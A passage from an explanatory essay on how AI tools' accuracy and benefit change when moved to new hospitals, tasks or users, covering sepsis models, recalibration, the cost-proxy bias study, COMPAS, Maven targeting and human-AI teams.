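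Two other reviews found similar losses. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, found that the area under the curve for intensive-care tools fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of work from 2015 to 2019, found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies. Individual results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%, so a buyer who planned for the average loss would greatly underestimate the loss for some tools.

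Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger drop in performance and found none, so they could offer no rule for predicting large drops. Some of the drop may also have little to do with moving the tool. Developers often try many models and publish the one with the best score. That score is partly luck, so it will tend to fall on new patients even in the same hospital.

Patel and colleagues make a more direct comparison, because they check one company's tools against that company's own figures. They pooled outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients:

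| Epic tool (mostly first versions) | Epic's area under the curve | Pooled result from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of these studies tested first-generation models and that hospitals can localise its current sepsis model. This is fair, and the four-hospital results support it for sepsis. It also means a hospital still running an original version has little reason to rely on the original figures.

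### Tools that held up

The Deterioration Index, which estimates whether a patient will soon need intensive care or die, lost almost nothing on average. Having a clearly recorded outcome may have helped, since two hospitals are less likely to disagree about a death than about the hour when sepsis began. But this can't be the whole explanation, because death and missed appointments are also easy to record, and the tools that predict them lost 0.13 and 0.15.

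The patients seem to matter more. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of cancer patients. The readmission tool scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke University hospitals, close to Epic's 0.73, but 0.51 among 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip outside hospital. Nearly everyone in such a group has a raised risk, so easy comparisons between the very ill and the nearly well no longer lift the tool's score. Even the Deterioration Index fell to 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients, though it stayed at about 0.80 in two others.

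Consistent definitions also help. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second sepsis model near Boston using the same definition of sepsis that Epic had used to build it, and the model matched Epic's figure without localisation.

Tools that read some kinds of medical image may also stay accurate in new settings. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review of software that detects a retinal disease in photographs of the eye, found a pooled sensitivity of 91% in nine externally validated studies and 90% in five others. This is weaker evidence than testing one tool in several places, because the studies covered different tools. A tool can also do well on outside data because the cases are easy. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson reports that Yu and colleagues found that one external set of breast ultrasound images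 contained very straightforward examples.

### When the better tool stays better

A test in the original setting can give a buyer a good idea of which of two tools will do better in a new one, even if both lose accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and unfamiliar data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data also tended to do better on the unfamiliar data. This pattern held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

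Suppose three earlier programs scored 80%, 85% and 90% in the desert and 50%, 58% and 66% in snow (invented figures). The points lie on a line, so we would expect a new program that scores 95% in the desert to score about 74% in snow. The desert test gives a useful forecast only because someone has already tested other programs in both places. Without those results, we could know that the two scores are highly correlated and still not know how much accuracy to expect in snow.

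This seems to conflict with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that models with equal ordinary scores behaved differently in stress tests. Both findings can be true if the models scatter around the line. An old score can then distinguish a model at 80% from one at 95%, but not two models that both score 95%.

Miller and colleagues also found cases where the correlation was weaker, including some artificially altered pictures and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that, of two models, the one that does better on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this because of the models those studies compared. It can happen, for example, when a model relies on a shortcut such as which scanner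 the hospital used. Old scores are therefore a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but a poor substitute for trying the shortlisted tools on local cases.

### Refitting, step by step

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis is a good example of how to refit a tool. It gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold have their sputum tested in a laboratory. Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has advised that programmes may use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. Scars from old tuberculosis, the X-ray machine and the mix of people screened can all change the scores. WHO does not prescribe one threshold for every country, and has published a toolkit to help programmes choose their own.

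The first step is to run the tool silently on local cases. Patel and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for hospitals, and it is what Tuttle and colleagues did near Boston. Suppose a district X-rays 2,000 people, hides the scores from staff, and gives everybody a sputum test. Testing people with low scores is expensive, but if the district tested only those with high scores, it would never discover whom the software had missed. The results might look like this (all figures in this example are invented):

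| Score | People | With tuberculosis | Share with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100 | 268 | 78 | 29% |
| 40–59 | 202 | 12 | 6% |
| 25–39 | 386 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 0–24 | 1,144 | 4 | 0.3% |

The last column is a simple form of recalibration, the second step. A score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of tuberculosis, and in this district it means about 6%. If a tool already states probabilities, statisticians usually correct them with a formula that uses the odds, p / (1 − p):

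log(corrected odds) = a + b × log(stated odds)

They estimate a and b from the local cases. Changing a moves all the risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. A stated risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. If b is 1 and a halves the odds, the corrected odds are 0.125 and the corrected risk is about 11%.

Recalibration with a positive b can't repair poor ranking, because it leaves the order of patients unchanged. It might help Epic's model for opioid addiction and overdose. In *External Validation of Epic* (2026), the model ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.815, but it underestimated the risk for people who came to harm and flagged only 185 of those 2,362 people. Because the ranking was good, correcting the risks and lowering the threshold could catch more of them, but would also cause more false alarms. These changes could not have fixed the first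 sepsis model at Michigan, which ranked patients poorly.

The third step is to reset the threshold, and the district can now compare the options:

| Threshold | Tuberculosis cases found | Specificity | Sputum tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78 of 100 | 90% | 268 |
| 40 | 90 of 100 | 80% | 470 |
| 25 | 96 of 100 | 60% | 856 |

Suppose the supplier had suggested 60, based on results from another country. Lowering the threshold to 40 finds 12 more cases for 202 more sputum tests, or about 17 tests per extra case. Lowering it again to 25 finds six more for another 386 tests, or about 64 each. In a 2014 document on new tuberculosis tests, the WHO asked for at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity from a test used to decide who needs further testing. Only the threshold of 40 meets both figures here. A district with few laboratory supplies might still choose 60, and a prison with an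 outbreak might choose 25, because the best threshold depends on how much harm a missed case would do as well as on the software.

The estimate is less precise than the table suggests. With 100 cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%, so the district can't be sure it has met the WHO's figure. If the result matters enough, the district needs to test more people.

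If no threshold gives acceptable results, the district can retrain the model on local data or ask the supplier to. Retraining takes far more cases than choosing a threshold. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for localising its second sepsis model. At the 3.3% sepsis rate near Boston, that would include about 1,150 patients with sepsis, whereas the district has 100 cases of tuberculosis. Retraining also produces a new model, which needs its own test on held-out cases.

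It is still unclear how much localisation improves performance. Tuttle and colleagues cite a localised version of the second sepsis model that scored 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction. In their own study, the standard version scored 0.86 and 0.62. But these results come from different hospitals, and Tuttle and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. A hospital could find out for itself by running both versions silently on the same patients.

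The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the tool is in use. The number of alerts is the easiest thing to monitor. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. A jump like this is a good reason to investigate, but the cause can't be determined from the count alone.

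The tuberculosis programme has to keep testing some people with low scores to find out whether accuracy has changed. At a threshold of 40, it would miss 10 cases among 1,530 people. A monthly sample of 100 low scorers would contain fewer than one missed case on average, so the programme would have to combine about a year of samples before it could conclude much. It would also need to repeat the silent run when the supplier changes the software, since a score of 40 may not mean the same thing in the new version.

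Monitoring is harder in hospitals because staff act on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and that these orders are part of their definition of sepsis. The alert can then appear more accurate because it helped the patient meet that definition. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which is somewhat reassuring.

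### Moving the benefit as well as the accuracy

A tool can keep its accuracy in a new hospital but help patients less, because doctors there may already recognise most of the cases or the hospital may lack the staff to respond. In the four-hospital study, the model ranked patients better at Emory (0.90) than at Michigan (0.82). But its typical correct warning at Emory came 1.4 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, compared with 7.1 hours at Michigan, so Michigan may have had more to gain despite the lower accuracy.

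There is little direct evidence of benefit. In its 2021 reply, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. That association could reflect other improvements in care. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths. The best evidence would be a randomised trial in which some patients get the alarm and others do not, but even its result might not hold outside the hospitals that took part.

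Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, worked out when researchers can carry a causal effect from one population to another. In the simplest case, their transport formula is

P*(y given do(x)) = sum over z of P(y given do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is whether the alarm is used, y is the outcome, such as death, and z is the patient's group. The star marks the new hospital. do(x) means that someone sets x, as in a trial, rather than observing which patients had the alarm. We take the death rate for each group in the trial and average these rates, weighted by the new hospital's mix of patients. The arithmetic resembles the reweighting of desert and snow pictures, but it uses outcomes with and without the tool instead of correct answers.

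Suppose a trial includes two groups of patients with serious infections, those who arrive through the emergency department and those already on a ward (again with invented figures):

| | Emergency arrivals | Ward patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the alarm | 12% | 20% |
| Deaths with the alarm | 8% | 19% |
| Share of patients in the trial hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Share of patients in the new hospital | 30% | 70% |

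In the trial hospital, the death rate is 0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 20% = 13.6% without the alarm and 0.80 × 8% + 0.20 × 19% = 10.2% with it, so the alarm saves 34 lives per 1,000 patients. In the new hospital, the death rate is 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 20% = 17.6% without the alarm and 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 19% = 15.7% with it, so the alarm saves 19 lives per 1,000 patients. The benefit falls by almost half, even though the alarm lowers the death rate for each kind of patient by the same amount in both hospitals.

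The calculation's most demanding assumption is that, within each group, patients in the new hospital would have the same death rates as those in the trial, with and without the alarm. If ward patients in the new hospital are older, or its nurses take an hour longer to respond, the formula gives the wrong answer. Grouping patients by age as well would deal with the first problem. The second is harder, because a trial in which every nurse responded quickly provides no data on slow responses.

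The trial must also have included patients from both groups, with and without the alarm, and both hospitals must define the groups in the same way. The alarm must not change which group a patient belongs to. For instance, a hospital could not use "received antibiotics within an hour" as a group in this formula, because the alarm is meant to move patients into it. And x must mean the same thing at both hospitals, including the software version, the threshold and what staff do after an alert. A hospital that refits the model has changed x, so even a well-run trial of the old configuration is only indirect evidence about the new one.

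## When the same tool is given a different task

A tool's validation can stop applying even if the tool stays in the same setting. Suppose a hospital keeps the same software, patients and threshold, but starts using the score to make a different decision. The images, patients and base rate all match the test, so none of the three kinds of distribution shift has occurred. But the test measured how well the tool predicts one outcome, y, and the users now need to know a different one, z. Even a strong result for y is evidence about z only to the extent that y and z occur together.

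### Health costs in place of health needs

Developers often train a tool on a proxy, an easily recorded outcome that stands in for the one they care about. Many American health systems, for example, run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to decide who needs the help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

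The developers had trained the tool to predict what each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

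The gap arose because Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care Black patients receive. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how sick they were. The researchers estimated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

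They also trained three new models on the same kind of records, changing only the outcome that each model learned to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
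| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model was a respectable predictor of illness by ordinary standards. The 3% of patients it ranked highest had 10.5% of the chronic conditions, about 70% of the share found by the model trained on illness. The share of Black patients in the top 3% was nearly twice as high with the illness model, but someone comparing only the overall figures might have thought either model would do.

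Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. The tool's developer confirmed the disparity in its own data from 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the developer had the tool predict a measure that combined health with cost, the measured gap in chronic conditions fell by 84%.

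Predicting costs made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and a finance department could still use the original tool to forecast spending. Finding a better proxy can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the same three outcomes. But all these checks relied on records of how ill the patients were. If nobody records what users care about, testers have nothing to compare the proxy with.

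### A supervision score at sentencing

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation services place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted it across the state in 2012, and judges began to see the scores in the reports they read before sentencing.

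In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentencing of Loomis, whom prosecutors had charged as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores warned that they were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The sentencing judge nevertheless cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

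A probation officer and a judge may use the same risk score for different decisions. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a high score reoffend (an invented figure). If a probation service gives all 100 extra meetings, 40 people attend meetings they did not need. If a judge imprisons all 100 because of the score, 40 people who would not have reoffended spend years in prison. The score is equally accurate in both cases, but a threshold that suits the first decision may be indefensible for the second. Sentencing also has purposes that a forecast of reoffending does not address, such as punishing the crime in proportion to its gravity.

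The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, within limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence because other independent factors supported it and the score had not determined whether he could be supervised safely in the community. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the justices warned that a judge who did not understand the tool's limitations could violate a defendant's right to due process. They noted concerns about how its risk factors correlate with race, and that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated it for the state's population. In a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that judges must put meaningful reasoning about such tools on the record.

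The limits bring the score closer to its original use, because whether someone can be supervised safely is roughly what COMPAS was designed to help with. The appeal to independent factors is less convincing. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file, and the judge had already counted Loomis's history against him, so the score partly repeated evidence the judge had. The judge also said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and if so, it did no harm in this case but was unnecessary.

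### Maven's growing list of functions

Unlike COMPAS, which moved from one decision to another, Maven has kept its old functions while the Pentagon has added new ones. The project began by finding objects in drone video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), the later Maven Smart System marks potential targets with yellow boxes and proposes weapons for each. CSIS reports that a user can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

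In September 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was finding further uses for Maven in logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (also reported in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by late September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

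Much of this growth may be harmless. A screen that lists how many shells a depot holds needs accurate records, and nobody has to validate a model for it. Validation matters once the software estimates or recommends something, and then each function needs its own evidence:

- To check whether a video frame shows a truck, a second analyst can look at the frame.
- To check a forecast that a brigade will run out of shells in 90 days, somebody can wait 90 days and count, although resupply may by then have changed the answer.
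- To check whether the software recommended the best aircraft for a strike, testers would need to know what would have happened with another aircraft, which nobody observes.

Good results on the first task are almost no evidence that the system will do well on the third. The growing number of users is no better as evidence, because they may value the system mainly for saving them from switching between eight others.

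### What a benchmark score covers

Giving older software a new task usually took a developer some work, which was at least an occasion to ask for a new test. A user can give a large language model a new task by typing a different sentence, so no tester can list all the tasks in advance. CSIS reports that Maven's language-model tools let users analyse documents they upload, and that one of them, Maven Logic, lets people build new functions without writing code.

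Buyers therefore tend to rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed ways of marking the answers. A benchmark score is an average over the tasks its designers chose, just as the 93% in the satellite example was an average over the terrain the testers chose. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to summarise reports (50% of requests), translate documents (20%) and draft plans (30%). A benchmark covers summaries and translations much like the headquarters' own, but no plans, and the model gets 90% of them right. Its accuracy over all requests could be anywhere from 63%, if every plan is bad, to 93%, if every plan is good. Adding more summaries to the benchmark would not narrow that range. Mistakes in the plans are also likely to do the most harm.

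Benchmarks also tend to favour tasks that are easy to mark. An exam question about tactics supplies the relevant facts and has an answer the examiners agreed on beforehand. An officer planning an attack has to notice which facts are missing, and several plans may be reasonable until the enemy responds. A model could do well on the exam by reproducing doctrine and still write plans that depend on a bridge nobody has checked.

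A test that resembles planning is closer to the task but may still leave out much of it. COA-GPT's score came from a video game in which the tool knew the position of every unit. CSIS's figure for language models in Maven, like the comparison of staff numbers, measures only efficiency. An anonymous official told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition.

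### From "this is a truck" to "this truck may be attacked"

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) propose questions to check whether a tool fits the decision people want to use it for. They first ask for a description of the decision, including its aims and the decisions before and after it. They then ask about construct, internal and external validity. Finally, they ask what benefit the tool is expected to bring, so that people can weigh it against the problems they have found.

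One of their most useful suggestions is to imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, write down what you would ask it, and compare that with the outcomes in the data. For a child-welfare hotline deciding which reports to investigate, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency's records show only whether someone reported the family again or officials later removed the child. Those records can include reports about families where there was no neglect and omit neglect that nobody reported.

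Coston and colleagues developed their questions with child welfare and criminal justice in mind, but they also suit a program that finds trucks in drone video. Under the law of armed conflict, a truck is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. The answers change a good deal when an army moves from finding trucks to deciding which ones to attack:

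| Question | "This is a truck" | "This truck may be attacked" |
|---|---|---|
| What would we ask the oracle? | Does the picture show a truck? | What is the truck doing, who is near it, and what would a strike achieve? |
| What do the records contain instead? | Analysts' labels | Commanders' past approvals, or reports written after strikes |
| How might the records mislead? | An analyst misjudged a blurred picture | An approval shows what a commander believed, which may have been wrong |
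| Do we learn the answer whatever we decide? | Yes, another analyst can look again | Often not, because nobody searches most of the trucks left alone and a wreck may not reveal its cargo |
| Which inputs plausibly bear on the answer? | Size, outline, wheels | Cargo, destination and users, which a camera overhead may not show |
| How might the new cases differ from the old ones? | Terrain, season, camera | Also local trade, the enemy's tactics and where civilians have fled |

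Better image recognition cannot close the gap between detecting trucks and identifying those that carry ammunition. Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road in a day and 30 of them carry ammunition to the front (invented figures). A perfect truck detector finds all 1,000 with no false positives. If somebody treats its output as a list of ammunition trucks, the positive predictive value is 3%. The same truck may also carry shells on Monday and flour on Tuesday, and look identical from above on both days. A model that receives only the picture cannot distinguish the two loads, however many pictures its developers collect.

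Training a model on past approvals would not solve this either, because it would learn which trucks commanders approved in the past. Predicting crime from arrests has the same problem. Coston and colleagues point out that a model can predict re-arrest accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes, because police arrest people of some races more often even for offences that all groups commit at similar rates. The labels used to train Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as possible targets, raise a similar problem.

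The change of task can cause harm even if nobody claims that a label is permission to attack. CSIS notes that human analysts remain responsible for checking Maven's labels. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a truck has done that job properly, but has not established whether attacking the truck is permitted. If the next person reads "confirmed" as meaning a confirmed target, both may have skipped that question.

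Coston and colleagues present their questions as a sketch and have not yet tried them out with practitioners. They also stress that good answers alone would not justify using a tool. In the truck example, though, the questions show what evidence is missing, which an accuracy score for truck detection would not have done.

### When skill does carry over

A result on one task can be evidence about another. Summarising reports accurately requires careful reading, which also helps with planning. Most employers reason this way when they hire someone based on an exam result.

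Sometimes there is direct evidence of such a transfer. Coston and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that officials will later remove a child from home. Removal is an official decision and may be a poor guide to harm, but the study found that the scores also identified children at greater risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay because of an injury. Hospitals record injuries separately from the agency's decisions, so this is better support than another agency record would be. It supports only part of the claim that the scores predict harm, because neglect often leaves no injury for a hospital to treat.

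The same kind of evidence could show whether benchmark scores predict skill at military planning. Testers could give several language models both the benchmark and a set of planning problems, with varied terrain and an opponent who reacts. Experienced officers would then grade the plans without knowing which model or human staff had written them. If the models with higher benchmark scores also wrote better plans, the benchmark could help in choosing a shortlist, as the desert scores did. A commander would still need to know how often a model's plans were bad enough to get people killed. Testers should also examine the results for each kind of problem separately, because an average can hide where a tool does badly. In the health-cost case, much of the tool's skill at predicting costs carried over to illness on average, but the loss fell mainly on Black patients.

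Failures do not carry over automatically either. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that critics of military AI too often treat a fault in one system as a fault in all of them. They compare a face-recognition system with software that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech. Bias connected with people's appearance is a serious worry for face recognition but hardly arises for the speech software, which might instead mistake a harmless local expression for something suspicious. By the same reasoning, Maven's poor results in the jungle are not evidence that it will miscount shells.

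Wood and colleagues also observe that a tool for processing intelligence and a tool for nominating targets can make the same mistakes equally often. The mistakes matter more in targeting because of what people do with the output. So even if testers showed that a tool's accuracy carried over perfectly, they would still have to decide whether it was good enough for the new task. An analyst estimating the traffic on a road can tolerate misidentifying one truck in ten, but a commander choosing which trucks to strike may not be able to.

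## When different people use the tool under different pressures

Commanders and doctors can reject what a tool suggests, so their decisions may be better or worse than one would expect from its accuracy score. Those decisions can also change when new users have different training, less time or more trust in the tool.

### One tool, several team results

Suppose an analyst working alone classifies 85% of pictures correctly and a program classifies 90% correctly. Both look at the same 1,000 pictures and decide whether each shows an enemy vehicle (the figures are invented):

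| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Analyst wrong | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

When the two agree, the analyst has no reason to change the answer, so the team gets 790 pictures right and 40 wrong. The rest depends on what the analyst does in the 170 disagreements:

| Analyst's habit in disagreements | Accepts the program's right answer (of 110) | Keeps own right answer (of 60) | Team accuracy |
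|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most of the program's errors | 99 | 48 | 94% |
| Always accepts the program's answer | 110 | 0 | 90% |
| Accepts half of its answers, at random | 55 | 30 | 88% |
| Never accepts its answer | 0 | 60 | 85% |
| Tends to accept it in the wrong cases | 33 | 12 | 84% |

An analyst who always knew which answer to trust would reach 96%, and one who always chose wrongly would fall to 79%. The analyst's and the program's separate accuracy scores are the same in both cases, so a buyer who knows only those scores cannot tell which result to expect.

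The team's accuracy also depends on how many errors the analyst and the program share. If both got the same 90 pictures wrong instead of 40, the team would reach only 91% even if it resolved every disagreement correctly. This could easily happen if the program had learned from labels written by similar analysts.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

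The published counts imply that the tool alone was right about 87% of the time, so the doctors improved with its help but were still less accurate than it was. In 94% of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer, the tool's answer or both were right. Every doctor answered alone first, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again, a weakness in the design that the researchers acknowledge.

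### What many experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a gap of 0.23 standard deviations). Teams did better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

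Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values call for some caution. The agreement with the earlier review is more persuasive, because the two reviews covered almost entirely different studies.

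Removing the human because the tool is better makes sense only if the tool stays better after it moves to a new setting. In the earlier satellite example, the program was right on 95% of desert pictures and 60% of snow pictures. Accepting every answer works well in the desert but badly in snow, where an analyst who is right 85% of the time should often overrule the program. An analyst who formed the habit of accepting every answer in the desert may not notice that it has stopped working.

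Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. This is only an association, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

### When the public asks a chatbot for medical advice

The doctors in the dermatology experiment were given the same question as the tool. Members of the public who consult a chatbot have to describe the problem themselves, and the chatbot can only respond to what they type.

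In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2026), Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave nearly 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what to do next. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used other sources such as online searches. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

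| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Tuoi Tre News reports that people using a model did no better than the control group. The right-hand column matters as much as the left, because a patient who calls an ambulance still gets one even if the reason for calling was wrong. On that measure, the models' accuracy had much less room to fall when people used them, since the models were wrong in over four cases in ten on their own.

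The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the losses: people often did not know which facts the model needed, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and users struggled to separate good advice from bad in the models' answers. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two people who asked GPT-4o about a severe headache. One wrote that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model advised going to the emergency room. It advised the other to rest in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

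The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone who is really ill may describe the symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All three came out in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, so the size of the gap in 2026 is uncertain.

More recent studies answer parts of the question. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using written cases and no human users. The tool gave too little urgency to 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to that study, notes that the 52% pools 16 variants of each case, and that the tool under-rated one emergency out of four on the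 basic versions. The reply also tested six frontier models, again without human users, on cases reworded in natural language. Four of them scored 4 to 13 points higher when they had to choose a lettered option than when they answered freely, so multiple-choice scores may overstate how well a chatbot performs when its users expect ordinary sentences.

Google studied the public in a randomised trial offered to 5,960 adults through its health app. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that people who used a structured assistant more often felt ready for a doctor's appointment than those who used a basic chatbot. Helping people feel ready is a reasonable aim for such a tool, but feeling ready does not show that they correctly identified their illness or its urgency.

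Trained users can do far better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, participants ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% of the time without one. The students presumably knew which symptoms to report and which suggestions made no sense, and almost all of them had used language models before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from people who are used to AI may not hold for people who aren't, so a hospital that gave the students' tool to patients in its waiting room could not assume they would do as well.

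### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Trained staff can also find that a tool does not fit their working day. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google had built a program that detects this damage in photographs of the eye, and in earlier tests its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the program in 11 Thai clinics.

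The nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken. Pupils shrink in bright light, which makes the retina harder to photograph. In the first six months, the program rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected images they thought they could read. Slow internet connections also delayed results while patients queued.

Refusing to grade a blurred image is safer than guessing, but under the study's rules a rejected image meant referring the patient to a specialist, often at a hospital some distance away. Patients would lose a day's work and pay for the journey, and many had no eye disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason.

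A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people with eye disease come to a clinic, and the program rejects the photographs of 21 and finds the disease in 90% of the other 79, or about 71 people. If half of those with rejected photographs travel to a specialist who diagnoses them all, the total rises to about 82, even though the program's sensitivity on the images it accepts is 90%.

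The researchers later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before any patient had to travel to hospital. This could help patients without any change to the model. A larger collection of test photographs would not have revealed the problem, because test photographs do not show whether patients have to travel.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool more than its reliability justifies. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a tool's advice despite evidence that it would help.

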